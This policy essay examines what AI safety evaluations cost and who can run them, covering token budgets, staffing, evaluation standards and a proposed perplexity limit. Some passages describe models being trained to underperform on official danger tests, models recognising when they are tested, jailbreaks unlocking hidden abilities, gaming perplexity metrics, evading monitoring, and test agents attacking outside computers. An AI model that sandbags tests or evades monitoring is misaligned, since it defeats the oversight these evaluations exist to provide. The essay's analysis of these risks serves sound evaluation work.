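Real bills are more complicated because developers charge more for text that a model writes than for text it reads. For *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Text that the model has recently read and that is stored in a cache costs $0.20 per million tokens. The cache price matters for agents because the software often resends the whole record of their work at every step. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that handle construction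 companies' finances, about 97% of tokens were input. With that share, the 4-billion-token test would cost about $35,800 on Fable 5.2 without the cache, or about $8,600 if 90% of the input came from the cache.

Reported testing costs vary widely. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects figures for many benchmarks. They include PaperBench, in which agents try to replicate machine learning papers, and Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which compares agents on nine benchmarks. *EarlyEval* (2026) gives prices for software engineering tests, and *LongSearchEval* (2026) estimates the cost of its own web search tests.

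| Test | What the price covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| *CFAgentBench* | One model, 40 tasks, five attempts each | $0.78–$2.98 for open-weight models, about $12–$57 for Claude models |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | One pass with the most expensive of three frontier models | Over $2,200 |
| *LongSearchEval* | Running the searches, then grading them | About $1,812, then $1,131 |
| PaperBench | One agent, 20 papers, with grading | About $9,500 |
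| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine benchmarks, once each | About $40,000 |

Repeating every run eight times, to measure how reliable the agents are, would raise the last figure to about $320,000.

Safety tests can use far more tokens than the 2 million in the example. For UK AISI's 71 hacking tasks, McFadyen and colleagues used results from five attempts per task with up to 50 million tokens each, or at most 17.75 billion tokens per model. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, by Bowley, gives AISI's figure of about $80 for a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6, or $0.80 per million. At that rate, the hacking tasks would cost up to $14,200 per model. Stopping each attempt at 2 million tokens would cut the maximum to $568. But AISI found that models solved some of the tasks only with budgets of up to 50 million tokens, so the cheaper test could make a dangerous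 model look safe.

According to Hugging Face, evaluators can cut the computing needed for some fixed question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best reduction is only a factor of 2 to 3.5, achieved by dropping all but the tasks that earlier agents solved 30–70% of the time. *EarlyEval* shortens tests by predicting partway through an attempt whether the agent will succeed, and ending the attempt once confidence in the prediction is high enough.

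These methods are useful for rankings but risky for safety tests. Dropping the hardest tasks removes those where a new dangerous ability might first appear. Stopping attempts that look hopeless could also prevent late successes like those AISI saw.

Hugging Face argues that academics, journalists and AI safety institutes now run out of money before they reach technical limits. This is convincing for academics. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) reports that its researchers avoided large tests of closed frontier models because of the cost. The argument is less convincing for government institutes, because even the $320,000 comparison would take only about 3% of the American centre's $10 million annual budget.

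### Staff, facilities and secret questions

Specialists are harder to get than computing time. The AI Security Institute has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams since November 2023, and it took two years to develop its testing software and infrastructure. Even evaluators who only use other people's tests need experts. *Lessons from Developing and Maintaining Open-Source AI Evaluations* (2025) reports that judging a published test's quality takes a lot of work and often requires knowledge of its subject.

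France eased this problem by pooling the staff it already had. Its institute, INESIA, brings together four existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. Another member, the measurement laboratory LNE, had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, according to LNE (2025). A state without such bodies would have to train or recruit people AI companies also want to hire.

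Some tests also need special facilities. An agent that can attack real computers has to run in a closed, monitored environment. AISI, despite its large staff, learned of its agents' attacks on outsiders three days after they began, so a smaller team can't assume it would notice sooner. Hosting the largest downloadable models takes supercomputer-scale computing power. Tests based on secret information about threats need a classified facility, which a private evaluator can't simply rent.

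An institute that has written hazardous test questions, such as ones about weapons, can't publish them, so each new evaluator has to write its own or persuade someone to share. The evaluator then has to protect them. If it sends them to a model on the developer's computers, the developer could record them and later train on them. The developer could hand over the model instead, but then it risks losing control of the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods handle this conflict badly, especially the evaluator's need for secrecy.

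### Bargaining power and language

Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that short testing periods, limited connections and expensive benchmarks all seem "downstream" of developers granting access voluntarily. This is less clear for expensive benchmarks, because hard tasks would use many tokens even if the law guaranteed access. But a developer could offer free tokens and more time, as Anthropic did for METR's eleven-week study.

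Britain can offer developers a large expert team and secret information about threats. A small state may have neither, and losing its customers would barely affect a large developer. Even a developer willing to give it access might be unable to, because the US government has at times restricted which foreigners may use the strongest models.

Testing in other languages takes more work because most benchmarks are in English. Someone has to translate the questions and check how well the judge model marks the answers. The International Network's exercise in ten languages gave two models 699 prompts per language, which produced 1,398 answers in each language. If a person needed two minutes per answer, marking one language would take almost 47 hours. The computing for such short answers costs little, so the main shortage is of people who know both the language and the subject.

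### Two governments with newer institutes

Kenya took part in the International Network's testing exercise, which covered ten languages. Singapore ran all the tests, so the other institutes could contribute without much computing power of their own, but they gained less experience of running a test.

With free software and a few thousand dollars, a Kenyan team could run public benchmarks on downloadable models, in English or Swahili. It could also test the chatbots Kenyans already use, and write questions about local elections, health advice or mobile payments that foreign institutes are unlikely to write. But without the developer's consent, it can't test an unreleased model, or a closed model with its safeguards removed. A large uplift trial on a closed model would need the same consent and hundreds of participants.

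India has an institute too, but it is not one of the Network's ten members. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, counts India among 11 jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or a similar body. At the AI Impact Summit that India hosted in 2026, several companies pledged to improve tests in different languages and settings. Better tests are needed. In the Network's exercise, only one native speaker marked the answers in Telugu, which tens of millions of Indians speak.

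The pledge doesn't give India's institute access to any model. India has far more users than Kenya and could bargain with access to its market. The EU's experience suggests this might not be enough, since its cybersecurity agency waited about three months for access to Mythos 5.

### A small evaluator in the market for software flaws

EquiStamp, a company that tests AI models for others, was asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws, known as zero-days. One can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten could cost $500,000 to $1 million, before any model was tested.

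One frontier company replied that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would avoid the purchase price, but it could expose outsiders to attacks like those that OpenAI's and AISI's agents carried out in July.

A firm of this size can still run hacking tests with known flaws in a sandbox, attack the safeguards of public products and study downloadable models in depth. It can also specialise. But it can't easily show that a frontier model is unable to find new flaws in well-defended software, because the test material alone may cost more than the contract pays. The American government can build a classified benchmark for this purpose, and it may already know of suitable flaws.

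### A company that adapts an open-weight model

A start-up might download an open-weight model, train it further on invoices and sell it as an accounting agent. Because it has the weights, it can test the model without anyone's permission, with or without safeguards.

A start-up can also learn a lot about its own product for little money. *CFAgentBench* tested three open-weight models. The best completed 67% of tasks on a single attempt, but only 38% on all five attempts. None of the three succeeded all five times on any of the tasks that people finish fastest. A start-up could find out for less than $3 whether its agent is this unreliable and, if so, add a human check before the agent pays anyone.

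The start-up would find it harder to test for weapons risks or loss of control. It probably can't judge answers about viruses, and it rarely knows what was in the original training data. The original developer's safety results may not apply either, because further training can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards.

Sometimes the developer supplies no results. In July 2026, the French non-profit CeSIA complained in *Attachez vos ceintures* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published no safety evaluation of Kimi K3. Moonshot AI had presented the model as the largest open-weight model yet released, with performance close to that of the best American models. A start-up that built on Kimi K3 at that point would have had to run its own safety tests, rely on another outsider's tests or go without.

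The heaviest testing duties in the EU and California apply to developers that use far more computing power than a typical start-up, so start-ups usually have no legal duty to run such tests. A $20,000 test would cost 1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $2 million, but 0.0001% for one that earns $20 billion. A paper in *Science*, written partly by staff of the EU AI Office, proposes a three-step check of whether a required evaluation is proportionate to its burden on the developer. *Science Policy Forum Paper*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the paper, lists computing, staff effort and disruption among the burdens. The check could spare a start-up a test that would reveal little, but a company's small size alone is a poor reason to skip a useful test, because small companies can also release dangerous models.

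### What the free tools change

AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024 for anyone to use. Inspect runs a test step by step, scores the answers and keeps detailed records. A companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations in subjects such as coding, reasoning and general knowledge.

More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, and government institutions in other countries also use it. METR built its own testing platform on top of it. Apollo Research, another specialist evaluator, switched from its in-house software to Inspect after a three-month trial, citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR and Apollo were already experienced, so their choice shows that Inspect is good enough for serious work, but not that a new institute could use it without help.

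AISI acknowledges that software is only part of what an evaluator needs. Its Engineering Playbook, which was new in July 2026, covers the rest in five layers:

- **Evaluate:** running tests that others can repeat
- **Isolate:** containing the model in proportion to the risk
- **Connect:** recording and controlling the cost of calls to developers' models
- **Run:** giving researchers machines, data and computing power
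- **Scale:** hosting the largest open-weight models

Evaluators can adopt one part without the others, and AISI links to its code where it can. A new team could save months of design work and avoid some known mistakes, but it would still have to pay for the machines and find engineers to maintain them.

According to AISI, INESIA's post *What should evaluators prioritise when resources are limited?* recommends that once evaluators know which decision the test will inform, they start with a light test and go deeper only if it finds something. Evaluators should also state the limits of their work in the report. Starting with a light test is a good way to find problems with limited resources, but a light test that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety.

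The International Network expects that outside evaluators will often be short of resources, but its July 2026 guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, leaves open whether versions of a test that use less computing count as good practice. UK AISI reports that the network's members expect quality checks, such as reading transcripts, even from evaluators with little money.

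Singapore's tools are aimed more at companies that use AI. Its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* helps a company choose what to measure. For example, a company that uses AI to sort job applications may care most about not rejecting strong candidates, or about not letting weak ones through. Another tool, Moonshot, is software for testing AI that comes with many public benchmarks installed. It is unrelated to the Chinese developer of the same name.

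NAAIMES refers evaluators to both, so they have some standing among the Network's ten members, though this isn't evidence of how many companies use them. They suit the accounting start-up well, but they are much less useful to a government that wants to know whether a frontier model could help someone make a virus, because the public benchmarks leave out the hazardous questions.

Free software therefore removes most of the cost of writing test code and reduces the need for engineers. It doesn't lower the price of tokens, although better cost controls can prevent waste. It also doesn't supply virologists, Telugu speakers or zero-day vulnerabilities, or give an institute more influence over a developer.

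*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a proposal from the University of Oxford, recommends accrediting evaluators, providing public tools and having someone broker evaluators' relationships with AI companies. A broker could spare a small evaluator from negotiating alone, but this would still depend on the developers' willingness to take part.

### Relying on other people's results

Perhaps small states and companies don't need much testing capacity of their own. A model's weights are the same in Nairobi as in London, so if AISI has shown that a model gives beginners substantial help with virology, a second trial in Kenya would add little. Kenya would do better to spend the money on something AISI has not tested.

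Hugging Face makes a similar argument about cost. A developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each pay for nearly the same test, because the earlier testers published only a score. If testers published full records in a common format, the next team could start from those and spend its money on new questions. Hugging Face thinks using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods of shortening tests combined. That seems optimistic for agent tests, where using a result twice halves the cost and shortening the test can save at least as much. But sharing results doesn't require anyone to drop the hard tasks.

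Smaller states and evaluators cannot rely on other testers' results when those results are not published, as with some of the American centre's evaluations. Publishing full records of hazardous tests is also unwise, and these are the tests that small evaluators are least able to run themselves.

Other people's results may also not cover the language or the version of a model that a small state or company uses. A test in English is weak evidence of how a model's safeguards work in Swahili, and a test of the original model may not apply to a version that a start-up has trained further. Small states and companies need their own tests for these cases, which are among the cheapest tests to run.

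Smaller states also need a few people who can judge the tests that others run. A ministry that doesn't know to ask how many attempts a model had at each task could easily misread its score. Training such people costs much less than building a laboratory. It would also help a government decide which claims to accept from a developer with a product to sell or a foreign institute with its own national interests.

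## Technical standards and the argument over a common protocol

A small state could rely on another country's test results more easily if both countries tested models in the same way. Other industries use technical standards for this. A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out an agreed method, such as how to measure the strength of steel, so that different laboratories can repeat it. People also use the word for looser arrangements. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July the US government was negotiating voluntary standards for the release of advanced models. Such terms may affect when a company releases a model, but they don't give a laboratory a method to follow.

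### From common practice to certificate

A testing practice usually begins as guidance, when an institution writes down what it or others already do. The UK government did this in October 2023 with its list of nine practices. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes the industry's current tests of weapons, cyber and autonomous abilities. Guidance can appear within months because few people have to agree to it.

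The next stage is a draft for public comment, which NIST's AI 800-2 reached in January 2026. NIST also has a "Zero Drafts" project, in which it writes early texts for standards organisations so that they can finish sooner.

Reaching consensus takes longer, though the International Network reached a limited one quickly. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published a list of agreed practices on February 13, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). AISI announced the finished guidance on July 23. The work took about seven months, but it involved only ten members, and the guidance is voluntary.

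The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) usually take about three years to write a joint standard on computing. Experts prepare a draft, and national standards bodies then have 12 weeks to vote on it. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If it needs technical changes, a second vote follows.

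A standard has little effect until companies, buyers or regulators adopt it. China took about two years to go from a first draft to a national standard in force. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, released draft security requirements for generative AI services in October 2023 and a final technical document in February 2024. China published the national standard based on that document in April 2025, and it took effect that November.

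Finally, an independent auditor can certify that an organisation follows a standard, but auditors also need rules. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, their standard for managing AI, in December 2023, and published requirements for the bodies that certify companies against it 19 months later.

### Which documents contain a test

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess risks, assign responsibilities and keep records, so a certificate is evidence of orderly management but not of what a model can do. ISO and IEC have also been working on a series about AI testing that includes red teaming. Their broadest recent agreement is the Seoul Statement, issued with the International Telecommunication Union in December 2025. ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025) lists the statement's four commitments, which concern social effects, human rights,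 wider participation and building skills, but not any particular test.

The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards to support the AI Act. The European Commission requested them in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the work ran late. The request covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants, but not general-purpose models. Developers of frontier models can rely on the Code of Practice until a European standard covers those models.

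| Body | Document | Status | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | AI 800-2 | Draft from January 2026 | How to plan, run and report a benchmark evaluation, but not which benchmark |
| ISO and IEC | ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in 2023, with certification available | Management procedures |
| CEN and CENELEC | Standards for the AI Act | Missed the April 2025 deadline | Requirements for high-risk uses |
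| TC260 | Security requirements for generative AI services | In effect since November 2025 | Tests of content, with sample sizes and pass rates |
| Frontier Model Forum | Reports and briefs | Industry guidance | Current practice, with no required test |
| MLCommons | AILuminate | Benchmark, first released in December 2024 | Prompts, a judge and a grading scale for chatbot safety |

Only TC260 and MLCommons, an engineering consortium, specify tests. TC260's 2024 document required a service to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones, so a company couldn't pass by making its model refuse everything. MLCommons's AILuminate grades a chatbot's answers to prompts in 12 hazard categories, including weapons. Both mainly test how a product responds, so a model could pass and still have dangerous abilities that a jailbreak would unlock. None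 of the documents in the table sets a test for uplift, hacking skill or autonomy.

### One protocol or several

The most obvious benefit of a common protocol is that results can be compared. At present, a government that sees two companies' scores often can't tell whether the lower one reflects a weaker model or a less thorough test.

But once everyone knows which test counts, developers can train for it. They usually want a higher score, but on tests of dangerous abilities a company has a reason to want a lower one, since it may spare the company extra safeguards. It could train a model to do badly on questions like those in the official virology test while leaving most of the model's knowledge of viruses intact. Secret questions reduce the problem. MLCommons published 12,000 practice prompts for AILuminate and kept another 12,000 hidden. But practice prompts have to resemble the hidden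 ones to be useful, so a developer can still use them to prepare for the test. Several different tests would be harder to prepare for.

Supporters also want less duplicated work. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* argues that countries could keep different rules, voluntary or mandatory, and still support them with nearly the same evaluations. Companies would then spend less on operating across borders, and new ones could enter the market more easily. Avoiding repeated tests would matter most just before a release, when outside testers have little time.

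Some of that duplication is useful, though, because a second test can catch what the first one missed. Suppose a test has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability because of its design. If three institutes all run that test, the chance that all three miss the ability stays close to 20%. If they instead run three equally good, independent tests, the chance falls to 0.2³, or 0.8%. Real tests are never fully independent, since many institutes use the same public benchmarks and judge models, so the true benefit is smaller.

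A common protocol would also stop developers from choosing the most lenient test. This is a strong argument, but only against a system that lets developers choose. The table continues the example, with the added assumption that each test has a 10% chance of wrongly failing a harmless model.

| Rule | Chance that a dangerous model passes | Chance that a harmless model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses one common test | 20% | 10% |
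| The developer needs to pass only one of three tests | 49% | 0.1% |
| The model must pass all three tests | 0.8% | 27% |

Using a variety of tests is therefore much more dangerous than using a common test under one rule and much safer under another, although the safer rule would delay many harmless models. A regulator could also prevent developers from choosing lenient tests by assigning the evaluators, who could still use different methods.

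The common test might be too lenient as well, and a formal standard is slow to change. The strongest models outgrew METR's enlarged task suite within months, so a standard that took three years to write could become obsolete several times before it was published. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes the science of measuring AI safety as relatively immature, with basic questions about what to evaluate and how to analyse the results still hard to answer. Standards bodies could reduce the risk of obsolescence by standardising the stable parts of a method, such as how to report uncertainty, and letting testers replace the tasks.

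A ready-made protocol would benefit small actors because they would not have to design their own. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI's Inspect software could become the standard tool for public bodies, non-profits, testing firms and developers, which would lower costs for new firms. They also expect it to give British firms an advantage. NIST says the American centre takes part in the International Network to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". China is not a member, so a protocol from the Network would be shared by only some countries.

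Whoever writes the protocol decides which risks it covers. A British virology test would serve Kenya well, but a common test written abroad could easily leave out local risks, such as false advice about voting. *A five-step roadmap* recommends balancing standardisation with customisation for different languages, cultures, uses and norms. The case for a single protocol is therefore strongest for dangers that are the same everywhere and that testers already know how to measure. It is weak for loss of control, because models can recognise tests, which still makes their good behaviour hard to interpret.

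### Sharing less than a whole protocol

Institutions could run different tests but score and report them the same way. They would all state the number of attempts, the token budget, the human baseline and the uncertainty, as existing reporting checklists recommend. Readers still couldn't rank two models given different tests, but they could see why the scores might differ. A developer could still pick an easy test, but outsiders would be more likely to notice.

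Some developers support part of this approach. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and incident reporting, and for national and international standards that complement each other. OpenAI wants the United States to lead the work. Common incident reports seem easier to agree on than common tests, because a developer can describe what an agent did without first deciding how to measure the ability behind it.

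Mutual recognition goes further, because one country accepts another's results instead of repeating the test. The OECD has a well-established system of this kind for chemicals. If a laboratory tests a chemical by agreed methods and meets agreed quality rules, other participating countries must accept the data. Each government still decides for itself whether the chemical is safe enough to sell.

In AI, Singapore could accept a British virology trial, and Britain could accept Singapore's results on safeguards in Asian languages. Each would keep its own threshold for action. But first they would need to know that their laboratories get similar results. When Korea and Singapore built the same test separately, most of their scores were close, but one pair differed by 23 points. A sensible start would be for institutes to test the same public model and recognise only the kinds of results on which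 they agree.

Recognition also requires a way to guard against poor laboratories, since a lenient one could give a model a pass that counts everywhere. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set requirements for British testing firms, especially those that test AI for critical infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service then certify firms that meet them. Certification could give foreign governments more reason to trust the firms' results, but it can't help with results that are classified or unpublished.

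On October 12, 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) set out a plan in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* to work with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal standards. The plan follows the British prime minister's commitment in September to work towards principles and standards for secure development and appropriate transparency. AISI argues that AI has outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks, and that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models. The institute invites developers to take part and does not seek to impose requirements on them.

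This order makes sense for young methods because testers can drop a bad practice more easily than a standards body can withdraw a bad standard. It also suits an institute that has no power over companies. But developers may support only the practices they already follow, and a company that skips the work faces no penalty. Formal standards could eventually give regulators and buyers something firmer to require, but AISI's plan can't guarantee this.

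### Perplexity as a test case

A dispute in late 2026 shows how hard it is to agree on even one number. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(next token)

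where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and Σ adds up the logarithms over the whole text. Perplexity itself is the exponential of this number. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one-quarter, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing blindly among four options each time. Lower is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity "pretraining loss" when they measure it before post-training.

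Pachocki suggested common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, linked the idea to the White House accord and hoped the field could agree on common limits.

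Perplexity avoids many of the choices that make other scores differ, such as the agent's tools and the number of attempts. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has remained useful for measuring progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It can also show changes in the pace of progress. OpenAI published figures for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Mowshowitz cautions that OpenAI's test text was small, and quotes the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement.

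However, figures from different companies are not comparable. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte text equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one company's software splits the text into 250 tokens and the other's splits it into 200, their log-perplexities will be 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens would give 0.2 for both. But the companies also use different texts, and OpenAI's came from its own code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures on December 4, he warned that readers could compare only the shapes of the two curves.

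This problem looks solvable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for all frontier companies. The dataset would have to stay secret, because a model trained on it would predict its text unusually well.

Kaplan's main objection is harder to answer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with o3's 149, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report. A limit set between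 those two losses would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Perplexity may therefore be a valid test of pretraining but a poor test of what the finished model can do.

Progress would therefore continue under a limit. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast open-weight reasoning models improved when their perplexity stayed the same. Their capability rose 52% as fast as that of the best open-weight models overall (confidence interval 35% to 75%), so a year's normal progress would take about 23 months. Ivanov treats this as the largest slowdown a limit could achieve and is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. Companies facing a limit would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could reduce the slowdown.

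Kaplan thinks this shift could itself be dangerous, because reinforcement learning may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A company could also keep improving its pretraining methods without using them. Larsen and colleagues warn that these unused improvements could leak to rivals, or cause a sudden jump in capability if the company later abandoned the limit.

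A developer could also cheat by making a model give zero probability to some token, because the model's perplexity becomes infinite if that token then appears. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would score terribly on this measure but still be very capable. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but they might miss a subtler change to the training method. To catch one, they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden ability. That requires much deeper access than most outside testers get now.

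Besides loss, Kaplan wants developers to track the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds measures of how much of that research AI carries out, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures relate more directly to the danger, but they are much harder to standardise. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, for example, depended heavily on the method of analysis.

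Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, with a reasonable third party to judge compliance, because companies could amend the limit as they found its faults. They are right that an incomplete limit can still slow progress, but the cases of GPT-4.5 and o3 are a good reason not to use perplexity alone. As a less demanding first step, before companies agree on any limit, an independent body could measure all their base models on the same secret text and publish the results per byte, next to the scores of the finished models.
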